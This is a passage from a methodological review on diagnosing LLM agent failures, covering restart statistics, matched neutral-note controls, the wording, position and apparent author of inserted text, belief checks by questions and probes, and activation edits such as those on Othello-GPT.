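Restarting each failed run several times reduces the effect of luck, but the gain soon levels off. Canale and Soulis recalculated their scores with fewer than five restarts per failure. With only one, a model's score changed by 3.2 points on average. The number of failures mattered more. They estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference between two of their leading models would take about 84 failures, and a 5-point difference about 337. Claims about a single run need many more restarts. Zhang ran 16 restarts for every action at 172 steps, and could distinguish the original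 action's effect from zero at only 3 of those steps.

Restarts of the same run are not independent, and neither are different runs of the same task. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 results from 20 tasks, 50 from each, and a success rate of about 50%. Treating the results as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points. If results from the same task have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be about ±12 points.

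A clustered bootstrap accounts for this. It draws tasks at random, with replacement, keeps all the results from each task together, and recalculates the recovery. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form the interval. In one of Pothuru and colleagues' comparisons, 21 failed runs came from only 10 questions. Treating the runs as separate gave an interval of 29% to 67%, and drawing whole questions gave a wider one of 24% to 75%.

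### What to report

- The number of attempts, failures and exclusions, with the reason for each exclusion.
- The restart point, the rule for choosing it, and whether the experimenter fixed that rule in advance.
- What the experimenter restored, and how closely the replay matched the original run.
- How often each note appeared, and how many steps the agent had left.
- The number of tasks, failed runs per task and restarts per run.
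- Success rates for the plain restart, the neutral note and the true-state note, as well as the recovery.
- An interval for the recovery that treats tasks as the unit.

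## Controls for the wording, position and apparent author of the inserted text

A true-state note gives the agent a fact, but it also adds text with a particular wording, position and apparent author. Any of these can change whether the agent succeeds, so the experimenter has to vary them separately from the fact before attributing any success to the fact.

A chat model's prompt is a series of messages, each labelled with a role. "User" marks messages from the person giving instructions, "assistant" the model's own earlier output, "tool" the results of its actions, and "system" the standing instructions. The experimenter can put "The key is in the drawer" under any of these labels. It looks like help from a person in a user message, an observation in a tool message, and the agent's own conclusion in an assistant message.

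### The same correct value in two forms

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues studied agents that had made a mistake and carried on. The tasks came from AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills a grid such as a weekly meal plan. The agent has to query tools to find the correct value for each hidden slot. The researchers took 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value and froze each two-thirds of the way through. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued every run for up to 24 steps.

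Agents often leave wrong values in place when the environment has accepted them. Of 1,074 earlier runs that agents declared finished, 393 still contained at least one such value.

The wrong value stayed in the grid throughout the experiment. Only the history differed:

| Version of the history | What the continuing model reads | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (O) | The history as it happened, with the wrong entry | 50.1% |
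| Neutral note (N) | The original history and a message with no information | 50.6% |
| Truthful note (T) | The original history and a message that identifies the wrong entry and gives the correct value | 65.8% |
| Completed action (F) | A falsified history in which the agent entered the correct value | 43.7% |

The score is the share of the next three unfinished slots that hold the correct value at the end. A wrongly filled slot counts as unfinished.

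The neutral note is a statement that the note contains no guidance, followed by the letter "a" repeated until the note is exactly as long as the truthful one. Both notes appear in a user message at the end of the history. The two histories without notes are also equal in length, because the researchers padded them with filler text.

The truthful note adds a message, so the fair comparison is with the neutral note. The completed action changes an existing entry, so the fair comparison is with the original history. Pakhomov and colleagues combine the two comparisons in one quantity, where each letter stands for the average score with that version:

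$$D = (T - N) - (F - O) = 15.2 - (-6.4) = 21.6$$

$D$ measures, in percentage points, how much better it is to present the correct value as a correction than as something the agent has already done. Its 95% interval is 18.2 to 25.1, and it was positive for both models. $D$ adds a gain to an avoided loss. The recovery from a belief intervention is only the gain, $T - N$, which is 15.2 points.

An agent that simply copied any value in its history would have scored higher with the completed action than with the original, which shows the wrong value. The tested agent instead scored 6.4 points lower, so having the correct value in the prompt isn't enough to improve performance.

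One possible explanation is that agents use the history to work out what remains to be done. If an experimenter rewrote the kitchen agent's history to show that it had already unlocked the front door, the agent would have no reason to look for the key. But this would account for only the 2.3 points of the loss that came from the slot in the rewritten entry. The other slots contributed 4.1 points, which Pakhomov and colleagues cannot explain.

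The researchers ran a follow-up with nine combinations of history and world. The history contained a false claim of success for one of two slots, or for neither, and the researchers repaired one of the two slots in the grid, or neither. They scored only slots they had neither mentioned nor repaired. The false claim did 4.6 points less damage there when they had repaired the slot it referred to than when they had repaired the other one. No version revealed the values of the scored slots, so the agents weren't copying answers. The result is shaky because it comes almost entirely from one of the two slots, and its interval just misses the 3-point margin set in advance.

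### A supplied answer or a repaired belief

The one slot that the truthful note named contributed 11.6 of the 15.2 points recovered, and the other scored slots contributed 3.6. The named slot counted towards the score in 272 of the 319 runs and usually made up a third of it, so a gain of 11.6 points means that the note made this slot roughly 40 percentage points more likely to end up correct. The slots that the note didn't name became about 6 percentage points more likely to be correct.

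In the other 47 runs, where the named slot didn't count, the note made no clear difference overall. GPT-5.5 gained 7.8 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 10.6.

The agents seem to have recovered more because the note supplied an answer than because it corrected their picture of the world. If the wrong entry had distorted an agent's picture of the whole task, correcting it should also have improved later decisions, but the agents mostly entered the value they had been given. That value came from the benchmark's answer key, so the agents no longer had to search for it.

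A separate experiment on the same 319 runs took the note apart:

| Note | Gain over the original history | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is wrong, with no replacement | 0.5 points | −1.8 to 2.8 |
| The correct value only | 11.7 points | 9.2 to 14.3 |
| The full truthful note | 16.5 points | 13.8 to 19.3 |

Inserting only the value kept about 70% of the gain from the full note. For GPT-5.5, the value alone worked as well as the full note, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained another 9.7 points from the rest of the note.

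The note without a replacement comes closest to correcting only a belief. In the kitchen example, it would be "The key is not on the table." The note contradicts the belief that the slot is finished, but the agent still has to find the right value. Since the note had no detectable effect, that false belief was probably not the main obstacle. But the step limit may have hidden some of the note's effect. In the main experiment, 71% of continuations used all 24 steps, so an agent that accepted the note may not have had time for another search. The models also wrote a short statement of their beliefs before each action. These statements could have shown whether the models accepted the note, but Pakhomov and colleagues scored the grid, not the statements.

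### Truth and form changed together

The first of eight limitations that Pakhomov and colleagues list is that they didn't vary the truth of the value separately from its presentation. The truthful note comes in a user message at the end, leaves the wrong entry visible and makes clear that something still needs fixing. The false completed action appears as the agent's own work in the middle of the history, hides the wrong entry and implies that the slot is finished. Any of these differences could contribute to the 21.6 points. The researchers could separate truth from presentation by also testing a false note and a truthful edit to the agent's own entry.

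The truthful and neutral notes also differ in apparent authority, because the truthful note is described as "oracle-verified" and the neutral note as empty. The comparison therefore controls for the presence, length and position of an extra message, but not for the authority of an official correction. Authority alone probably didn't produce the recovery, because the note without a replacement also reported a mistake and barely helped.

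The main result comes from two models, each continuing runs that other models had started. Pakhomov and colleagues chose the runs and wrote the notes, so the experiment can't measure how often a run's history conflicts with the actual state of the world in practice.

### Messages that are true in one world and false in another

A second experiment by Pakhomov and colleagues avoids several of these problems by changing the world under a fixed text. It uses AppWorld, the simulation of everyday apps. The researchers froze 65 runs at the first action that changed stored data, such as creating a draft email. They then varied two things independently. The message returned for that action (its receipt) reported either success or failure, and the database contained either the change or no change. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from all four combinations. These are the shares of continuations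 that completed the whole task:

| | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Failure receipt | 45.4% | 38.5% |
| Success receipt | 28.5% | 48.8% |

Compared with the failure receipt, the success receipt lowered success by 17 points when it was false (the change was absent) and raised success by 10 points when it was true (the change was present). The difference between these effects, called the interaction, is 27 points, with a 97.5% interval of 14 to 42.

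Both receipts come from the environment and appear at the same place in the history. Each is true in one world and false in the other, so any constant advantage from more encouraging wording cancels out. Averaged over the two worlds, results were about 14 points higher with a true receipt than with a false one. The receipts therefore give better evidence than the notes that the correctness of the information matters. The step limit stopped only 4 of 1,040 continuations, so it is not a concern here.

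The wording may still explain part of the interaction. The failure receipt includes the words "no application data was changed", which gives the agent a strong reason to repeat the action, while the success receipt is the app's ordinary confirmation. In runs where the action had added a database record, Claude Sonnet 5 added the same record again in 51% of continuations after a false failure receipt and in 4% after a true success receipt.

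Unlike Claude, GPT-5.5 repeated the exact request about equally often after either receipt, yet its success depended on the receipt even more than Claude's did. Success can therefore change without the change in behavior that the experimenter expected to cause it.

Pakhomov and colleagues later ran six more models. Across all eight, the interaction was clearly positive in six at the 97.5% level and in a seventh, GPT-5, at the 95% level. GPT-4o-mini showed no clear interaction. The effect also varies with the task, and was only 3.9 points when the researchers crossed history and world in AgentCE-Bench. The AppWorld figures come from a rewrite of the preregistered analysis, because the original script could not run on the collected data. A second, independent rewrite produced the same results.

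### Neutral notes with effects of their own

A neutral note made almost no difference in AgentCE-Bench, but in a separate AppWorld experiment it raised Claude Sonnet 5's success by 6.7 points. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a neutral note has no effect.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *REFLECT*, look for the step that caused a failure by replaying the run with a correction at the suspected step. If the outcome changes, they count that as evidence for the diagnosis. This reasoning fails if any added text can change the outcome. Pakhomov and colleagues cite these results from the work, for hints inserted into an agent's own history:

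| Hint | Errors corrected |
|---|---|
| Correct hint | 78.7% |
| Placebo | 46.3% |
| No hint | 35.6% |

The correct hint added 43.1 points over no hint. The placebo added 10.7 points, about a quarter of that gain, so the hint's content accounts for the remaining 32.4.

The content of the inserted text can make little difference. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared a generic retry message with hints based on a diagnosis of the failed run. On its 35 software problems, a hint describing the failure and a hint describing its causes each led to just one more solved problem than the generic message did.

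A plain rerun can't reveal the effects of inserting text, because it adds none. *AskALCF* (2026), which describes a support assistant for supercomputer users, tested a change to the assistant's instructions and included a rerun of the unchanged system. The change also affected the control questions, so the test couldn't show whether the new instruction had worked as intended or whether any edit would have had an effect. The paper concludes that the test needs a placebo prompt.

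Neutral text can also make an agent do worse. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave language models difficult questions along with passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer. Gemma, one of the four models, declined to answer 8.5% of the time with no passages and 57.8% of the time with these neutral ones. A quarter of the runs with neutral passages lacked the suggested answer that every run without passages included, but those runs are too few to account for the gap. Gemma may have treated an unhelpful passage as a sign that the answer was unavailable.

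A neutral note that lowers the agent's success rate would inflate the measured recovery, because the true-state note would be compared with an artificially low baseline. The experimenter can detect this by comparing the neutral note with a plain rerun. If their success rates differ, the experimenter can try several neutral notes with different wordings to check whether one phrase is responsible.

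### Position in the history

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested where to put a note after an agent's action has failed. The note described the failed action and advised the agent to repeat it, change it, or stop and inform the user, depending on the error. In one version, the researchers removed the failed action and its error message from the history and added the note to the user's earlier request. In another, they kept both and put the same note in a new user message at the end.

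For errors that the agent could not fix, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in these shares of cases:

| Form | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|
| Original history, no note | 95% |
| Failed action removed, note added to the earlier request | 2% |
| Failed action kept, note in a new message | 100% |

The note contained the right advice in both cases, but in one form it eliminated behavior the model had shown without help. An experimenter who tried only that form would have concluded that the information was harmful. Stronger wording didn't help a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which stopped in none of 60 cases when the earlier request included the instruction "Do not call any tool again". It stopped in 59 of 60 when a new user message came after the failed action instead.

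Most other models were much less sensitive. Without the two Llama models that failed to stop, the average difference between the two forms was 0.2 points or less. Woo and colleagues therefore don't recommend a single form for all models, and an experimenter can't assume that a position that works for one agent will work for another.

Better information can also outweigh a worse position. In a benchmark of failing tools, Woo and colleagues compared guidance in a new user message with guidance at the end of the tool's reply, which had generally been the weaker position. The guidance in the tool's reply did 17 to 19 points better. It came from a program that had access to the exact fault, while the program that wrote the user messages inferred the fault from the error text and gave correct guidance for only 30% of errors.

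Position can determine whether the agent reads the text. When Pagadala and colleagues put the page containing the answer at the top of search agents' results, the agents often didn't open it. Putting the decisive passage directly in the prompt removes the need to open a page, but the agent can still fail. The model Nemotron, given the passage this way, still used up its searches and gave no answer in 19 of 51 episodes.

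### Apparent author

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, changed only the label on a false statement. They planted an error, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other conditions, they added an exact copy of the error as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. Models explicitly rejected the error more often when it seemed to come from outside their own reasoning. The difference was 23 to 93 percentage points in the ten of twelve settings with a clear effect.

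The most effective label varied. On arithmetic problems, Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the error when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. It rejected a copy of the error in 3% of cases when the copy was presented as a tool result, 60% when it was presented as a plain user message and 87% when it was presented as a memory entry. Each figure comes from only 30 problems, but the gaps are large and the claim was worded identically each time.

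Comparisons with the original reasoning are harder to interpret because only the relabelled conditions contain a second copy of the error, so some of the improvement may come from repetition. Chen and colleagues also found that models often reached the right final answer without mentioning the error, so relabelling made errors more visible in what the models wrote but did not improve final accuracy. Changing the apparent author could similarly have a large effect on an agent's written reasoning and none on its success rate.

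In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) had earlier made a similar comparison with 14 models, attributing the same error to either the user or the model and keeping everything else the same. Keeping the wording the same is difficult because people and models usually phrase things differently. Pagadala and colleagues gave models passages containing the right answer, together with a wrong answer that the model had given earlier. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points when the wrong answer appeared as its own confident statement, and by 32.9 points when a user insisted on it and asked for confirmation. The larger drop may be due to the change of speaker or to the insistence. In some of their search experiments, Pagadala and colleagues removed this ambiguity by putting exactly the same sentence in the user's and the assistant's messages.

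Comparing apparent authors for the same true-state note can change the diagnosis. Suppose "The key is in the drawer" helps as a user message but not as a tool message. The agent can use the fact, but it may give too little weight to what its tools return. That could explain why it ignored the sentence about Anna, which also came from the environment.

### Repeated evidence and false notes

If the agent has already observed the relevant fact, a note also repeats it, and repetition can help by itself. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that giving models the whole prompt twice, without written reasoning, improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and made none clearly worse. On one task, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated content. These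 models were answering single questions, and agents that reason before acting may benefit less.

The corresponding control copies the original observation, word for word, to the end of the history. If this works as well as the true-state note, the agent needed to see its evidence again rather than be told the truth by an outside source. A false belief may still have caused the failure, since rereading the sentence about Anna could correct that belief.

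A false note tests whether the particular fact matters. The experimenter keeps the form of the true-state note and changes the location, as in "The key is on the shelf." In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), language models tutored simulated students in mathematics and were given a diagnosis of each student's misunderstanding. A further 530 dialogues used a deliberately wrong diagnosis. Their results didn't differ significantly from those with the correct diagnosis (p = 0.078) or with no diagnosis (p = 0.315). Without the wrong diagnoses, good results could easily have been credited to the correct ones.

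A false note can make an agent perform worse, so the gap between true and false notes can overstate how much performance the true note recovers. For the trained agents in Chen and Chen's household games, more than half of the gap between true and false hints came from the false hints sending them to the wrong place. The experimenter should therefore compare each note with a neutral one.

A true but irrelevant statement tests whether the agent is responding to individual words. An agent that reads "drawer" might open the drawer without taking in anything about the key. A note such as "The drawer is made of oak" mentions the drawer but not the key. Gumaan found that shared words can also spoil a placebo. To test why very small models repeat a failed command, he replaced the record of that command with a record of a different failure. This removed most of the tendency to repeat the original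 command but not all of it, because the two commands shared most of their words.

### Six controls for a true-state note

Few experiments include a closely matched neutral note. Pakhomov and colleagues collected passages from 360 related papers and had a language model check them for a neutral addition matched in role, apparent author, position, number of turns and length. The model found none. Fifteen passages discussed such a control and acknowledged that the experiment lacked one. Pakhomov and colleagues' own neutral note matches on all of these features except apparent author.

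The examples in this table use the agent that read that Anna had moved the key and then looked for it on the table. The true-state note, "The key is in the drawer", appears in a user message.

| Control | What the agent reads | Rival explanation | Result that would exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rerun | Nothing new | The agent would have succeeded on another attempt | Success is clearly lower than with the true-state note |
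| Neutral note | "This message contains no information about the task." | Any interruption at this point helps | Success is clearly lower than with the true-state note |
| Repeated observation | The original sentences about the door and Anna, copied word for word | Seeing the evidence again is enough | Success is clearly lower than with the true-state note |
| True but irrelevant state | "The drawer is made of oak." | Mentioning the drawer, or seeming to supervise the agent, is enough | Success is clearly lower than with the true-state note |
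| False state | "The key is on the shelf." | Any definite statement about the key helps | The agent goes to the shelf, and success does not rise above the neutral note |
| Same fact from another apparent author | "The key is in the drawer.", as a tool message | The agent is deferring to the user and not using the fact | Success rises about as much as with the user message |

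## Measuring the belief, and replacing it directly

Even with a closely matched neutral note, an agent may fail to recover only because it dismissed the true-state note, so the experimenter also needs to check what the agent believes. The experimenter can do this before the note, right after it, and just before the choice that matters. Each check should use a copy of the run, because a question left in the history would draw the agent's attention to the key.

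The experimenter can choose between five kinds of check:

| Belief check | In the kitchen | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question scored by logits | "Is the key in the drawer?" | How far the model leans towards one answer | The model may copy its answer from the note |
| Question to the paused agent | "Where is the key?" | What the agent can work out when asked | The agent may not have worked it out before acting |
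| Stated reasoning | "The key must be on the table." | What the agent writes before it acts | The agent may have settled on its action before writing this |
| Revealing choice | Which piece of furniture the agent gives away | Which location guides a choice | Habits and other goals also guide choices |
| Activation reading | A classifier predicts the key's location from the activations | What information the network contains | The network may not use that information |

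### Yes-or-no questions

Wang and colleagues tested their yes-or-no questions against what their agents wrote next. In 100 sampled cases, they asked the agent about a fact it had just observed, then let it continue and noted what its next thought implied about that fact. The agent had answered "no" in 96% of the cases where the thought implied "no", and "yes" in 92% of the cases where it implied "yes". A model that always gave the same answer could not have scored well on both.

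The answers therefore predict the agent's written reasoning, but this doesn't show that either one determines what the agent does. The same model produces both from the same history, so they can agree for that reason alone. An agent that visits places in a fixed order could answer that the key is in the drawer, write the same in its next thought, and still search the table. A stronger validation would compare the answers with the agent's actions in situations where "yes" and "no" call for different actions.

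Wang and colleagues also validated the questions on ordinary histories, which contain no true-state note for the agent to copy. When there is a note, the experimenter can make copying harder by asking about a consequence the note doesn't mention, such as "Can you pick up the key without opening anything?" To answer correctly, the agent has to combine the note with the fact that the drawer is shut.

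### Questions to a paused agent

In their grid game, Okcu and colleagues put 38 questions to gpt-oss-20b, such as whether the next cell was a wall and where the key was. On 33 states used to study failures, the model's single most likely answer was right 93.9% of the time about neighbouring walls, but only 67.4% of the time about whether the key was in a neighbouring cell. When they instead sampled ten answers and took the most common one, accuracy on the key rose to 97.0%. A single answer can therefore suggest that an agent lacks information it usually reports correctly.

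Okcu and colleagues also interrupted the model's written reasoning about a move at many points, forced it to choose immediately among the four directions, and recorded which one it preferred. At some of these points, they also asked it six questions about the current state. The preferred direction changed 682 times, but any of the six answers changed between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. All six answers stayed right in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one.

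Most changes of plan therefore happened without a visible change of belief, at least on the facts covered by the questions. Still, adding the answers to behavioural measures improved predictions of which good choices would soon turn bad, from 0.273 to 0.334 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Asking can also change the result, because the agent may work out where the key is only when someone asks.

### Stated reasoning

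An agent's written reasoning is easier to collect, since the agent produces it anyway. But the agent may have settled on an action long before it says so. In Okcu and colleagues' experiment, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In nearly all of the 753 decisions where the researchers could identify a written commitment to the move, the preference had settled before the commitment, typically 523 tokens earlier. A sentence such as "The key must be on the table" could likewise justify a search the agent was already going to make.

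The text still affects the choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, the model switched to it in every case where it had given its original choice a probability below 0.7. Even when that probability was 0.95 or more, the model switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases.

In another test, they combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from a different one. Although the prompt still showed the current grid, the model gave an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move it had originally made from that prompt. Neither test isolates a belief, because the added text favoured a particular move as well as describing the world.

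### Choices that reveal a belief

Opening the drawer is a poor test of the agent's belief because it is also the first step towards success, so the experimenter would count the same event twice. A separate choice can test the belief instead. Suppose movers are about to take either the table or the cabinet that contains the drawer, and the agent decides which. An agent that wants the key and believes the key is in the drawer should let them take the table.

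This choice also depends on whether the agent thinks ahead, and an agent might give up the table for unrelated reasons. The experimenter can reduce the ambiguity by changing the key's location in some copies of the run and something irrelevant, such as the colour of the drawer, in others. If the agent's choice depends on where it thinks the key is, the choice should change with the key's location but not with the irrelevant detail.

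Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, built a large test on this principle. A model reads about an event and chooses one of six actions, such as option A, option B or deferring the decision. The experimenter changes a decisive part of the description, such as a reason, a memory or a prohibition, and fixes the correct action in advance without showing it to the model. The score is

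$$B = P(\text{correct action} \mid \text{decisive state changed}) - P(\text{action changes} \mid \text{irrelevant cue changed})$$

An agent that follows 90% of the decisive changes but also reacts to 30% of the irrelevant ones scores 0.60. Subtracting the rate of reactions to irrelevant changes stops a model from scoring well just by changing its action often.

In one experiment, Jia varied how much of the description two models received. These are the shares of correct actions:

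| What the model reads | gpt-5.4-mini | qwen3-max |
|---|---|---|
| Full description | 100% | 100% |
| Decisive part only | 100% | 100% |
| Action prior only | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Surface context only | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Decisive part taken from another event | 0.8% | 1.7% |

When the decisive part came from another event, gpt-5.4-mini chose the action that fitted that event 95.8% of the time, and qwen3-max did so 53.3% of the time. The decisive part clearly controlled the choice, but Jia discloses that in this experiment it contained the code for the action, so it was more like the note "Next, open the drawer" than "The key is in the drawer." The result shows that the models follow a field containing the action code, but provides little evidence about whether they can draw the right action from a fact.

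Jia also tested the effect of removing the decisive information. Across four open-weight models, removing the relevant field lowered accuracy by only 4.1 percentage points on average. A stricter version with Qwen2.5-32B removed the information more completely, and accuracy was 3.7%, compared with 99.8% for the full description. The milder version had probably left the same information elsewhere in the prompt. An experimenter who deletes or changes a fact to test a belief has to look for other copies of it.

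The binding score also helped predict success on a more realistic task, in which six models had to find the files responsible for 300 reported software bugs. Jia first predicted success from measures such as the model's identity and its confidence. Given one success and one failure, this prediction ranked the success higher 87.3% of the time, and adding the binding score raised this to 93.5%. This correlation doesn't show that stronger binding would make an agent find more of the files. Jia uses "causal" only for the experimenter's changes to the prompt and makes no claim about the mechanism inside the model.

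### Reading activations

To read a belief from activations, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact from them. Okcu and colleagues trained probes for the agent's position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. They tested the probes on states that were not in the training data:

| Fact | Probe accuracy before reasoning | Probe accuracy after reasoning |
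|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent has the key | 100% | 89.5% |
| Whether the door is open | 100% | 88.6% |
| Exact position | 34.8% | 13.1% |
| Position to within one cell | 95.5% | 60.8% |

Guessing the exact position at random among the 39 open cells would be right 2.6% of the time. After reasoning, the position was harder to decode, but the agent's moves fitted its decoded beliefs better. Okcu and colleagues measured this fit with a "belief-action gap", the value an agent loses by not taking the best action under its decoded belief. The average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. However, they had to infer what the agent valued from its choices, and the resulting model predicted only 45.2% of its moves after reasoning. Some of the gap may therefore reflect errors in the inferred values.

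Probe accuracy may be lower because the agent no longer needs its position once it has settled on a move, rather than because it has forgotten it. The probes were also less accurate than the model's answers to direct questions about neighbouring walls. On 15 matched states, the model answered every question correctly, while the probes' accuracy ranged from 73.3% to 100%, depending on the direction.

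A probe trained to predict the true state might detect the sentence about Anna in the activations and output "drawer", even if the agent is acting as though the key were on the table. To distinguish the agent's belief from the true state, the probe needs training examples in which that belief is false. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) adds that a network generally can't infer the exact hidden state from what it has read so far. A probe should therefore predict the information state instead.

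### The same model in different software

The program that connects a model to its environment, often called a harness, can also change the result of a belief check. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (Yi and Song, 2027) kept the model, the task and the starting record the same and varied only the harness. One of the six harnesses showed the model everything. The others summarised errors in a structured form, blocked risky commands, recorded repairs, verified only some steps, or skipped resource-intensive checks.

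With each harness, the model forecast how the task would develop over several imagined steps. It reported its progress, the likely cause of failure, the constraints, some numerical estimates and a recommended next action. Yi and Song combined the differences between two forecasts into a score from 0 (identical) to 1. On eight coding tasks with three random seeds each, forecasts made with the other harnesses differed from those made with the unfiltered harness by 0.39 to 0.48 on average.

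Much of this score comes from two components that were almost always at their maximum. In a longer version of the experiment, the difference in recommended actions was 1.000 at every forecast length, and the difference in constraints was at least 0.983. Together these components have 30% of the weight, so they add about 0.30 to the score. The remaining components differed by 0.13 to 0.26. The maximum values may partly reflect differences in wording, because when Yi and Song sorted the recommended actions into six broad types, the harnesses disagreed in only about 32% to 60% of cases.

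The score also depends on how its five components are weighted. Weighting them equally raises the largest difference at five steps from 0.479 to 0.597. The main results compare only different harnesses, so it isn't clear how much two forecasts would differ if the model repeated the exercise with the same harness.

Pairs of forecasts that differed more about the world also differed more often in the type of action recommended. Yi and Song divided 840 pairs into four groups by how much their non-saturated components differed. The recommended action type differed in 28.0% of pairs in the most similar group and 59.5% in the least similar. These are recommendations within imagined runs, so they don't show that the agents would have acted differently.

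The experimenter should run the belief check in the same harness as the task. If the agent sees raw error messages during the task but a tidy summary during the check, the check may measure a belief the agent didn't have when it failed.

### Overwriting a written belief

An agent given a true-state note still reads the history that misled it, and has to decide which of the two to trust. Kumar and colleagues' probability lists have the same limitation, since the agent can consult a list and still rely on its own reading of events.

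An agent built like ABBEL, which rewrites a belief text at each step instead of keeping its history, offers a way around this. It chooses each action in a separate call to the model, where it sees only the task instructions and the belief text. An ordinary agent with a note chooses from $(h_t, s_t^*)$, but this agent chooses from its belief text alone:

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid b_t)$$

The experimenter can therefore replace $b_t$ with a corrected text $b_t^*$ so that the agent has no earlier evidence to weigh against it. For example, Lidayan and colleagues found that agents in Mastermind, a code-breaking game, sometimes wrongly concluded that the secret code could not contain a repeated character. The experimenter could delete only that conclusion from the belief text and see whether the next guesses improve. As a control, the experimenter could reword the false conclusion without correcting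 it.

Lidayan and colleagues didn't run this test in their main experiments, but they trained agents to write more accurate beliefs. The agents played a game of guessing a three-character code, where a program can work out which characters are still possible in each position. Training rewarded a belief text when it matched the program's answer. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the reward reduced wrong guesses per game from 10.8 to 9.0, compared with 9.7 for an agent that kept the full history. For a 14-billion-parameter model, wrong guesses fell from 9.8 to 8.3, the same as for the full-history agent. The results suggest that better beliefs led to better guesses, but the extra training may have improved the models in other ways.

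Because the belief text is also the agent's memory, a corrected version that includes facts the agent had lost would repair its memory as well as the false belief. To avoid this, the experimenter should change only the false statement. The agent can also misread the corrected text when it chooses an action, or reintroduce the error at the next update. The result applies only to agents of this kind, since an agent with its full history might have noticed the contradiction earlier, as Lidayan and colleagues observed.

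### Changing the board inside Othello-GPT

Researchers can also change a belief by editing the model's activations, leaving the text unchanged. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did an early experiment of this kind with Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs and flip their opponent's. They trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. They gave it neither the board nor the rules, but its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

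Probes could read the board from the model's activations. The best ones classified squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe classified one square as holding a different disc. They then checked whether the model's predicted moves were legal on the altered board.

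| Type of altered board | Errors per board with the edit | Errors per board without the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable in a real game | 0.12 | 2.68 |
| Impossible in a real game | 0.06 | 2.59 |

Changing one disc can make moves on other squares legal or illegal, and the model's predictions changed accordingly, so the edit did more than make the model name the altered square. The result for impossible boards is especially useful because no sequence of legal moves could have put the model in that state.

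After Li and colleagues changed a disc in one layer of the network, the next layer could restore the original, presumably from information that the edit had not touched. They therefore had to repeat the edit in every later layer.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) simplified the method. It describes each disc as "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white, and changes the board by adding a vector $p_d$ to the activations $x$ at each layer:

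$$x' = x + \alpha\, p_d(x)$$

Here $d$ is the desired content of the square and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the study of Othello boards to larger language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and compared how the models represent the game.

### Competing answers in large language models

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) edited activations in general-purpose models. They gave the model a false statement, such as that the capital of France is New York, and then asked "What is the capital of France?" "Paris" and "New York" then compete inside the model while it reasons. To measure how strongly each is present, they copied activations into a separate prompt that asks the model to describe something,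 and checked which city it named.

The measure is the score for the true answer minus the score for the false one, so a positive result favours the true answer. Claims affect it most, though neutral mentions also have an effect. For Gemma-3-27B, the median was 0.45 with no added text, 0.34 after a neutral mention such as "New York is a city", and −0.35 after a direct claim that the false answer was correct.

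They then took an activation that encoded the answer the model had not chosen, $h'$, and added it repeatedly while the model reasoned:

$$h \leftarrow (h + \alpha h')\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h + \alpha h' \rVert}$$

The fraction restores the activation's original length, so the edit changes only its direction. Across two tasks in Gemma and Llama, the edit moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases. Any movement in that direction counted as a success, even if the answer didn't flip, so chance would give about 50%. The edit could also flip answers when Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues kept the written reasoning fixed, while noise and unrelated activations had no similar effect.

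This is good evidence that the model's internal state affects its answer separately from the text it has written. It is weaker evidence about beliefs in the sense used for agents, because Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define a belief as a concept that guides the model's response, whether or not the model takes it to be true. Also, the concept and the answer are the same words in their main example, so an edit that strengthens "New York" might promote those words directly. The Othello edit avoids this problem because its effects appear on squares other than the one edited. For the kitchen agent, a comparable test would change the encoded location of the key and check whether the agent gives up the table to the movers.

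### What an edit can show that a note cannot

When the agent reads a note giving the true state of the world, it has to take in the fact, work out what it means for the key, and choose an action. If the agent then succeeds, its earlier failure could have come from any of these steps. An activation edit can test them separately.

Suppose a reliable probe shows that the activations still encode "table" after the agent has read about Anna, so the agent has failed to update its belief. The experimenter changes the encoded location to "drawer", adds no text, and lets the agent choose. If the agent now opens the drawer, its choice depends on the encoded location, and the later steps work. If the activations instead already encoded "drawer" when the agent searched the table, the agent had registered the move but failed to use that information correctly.

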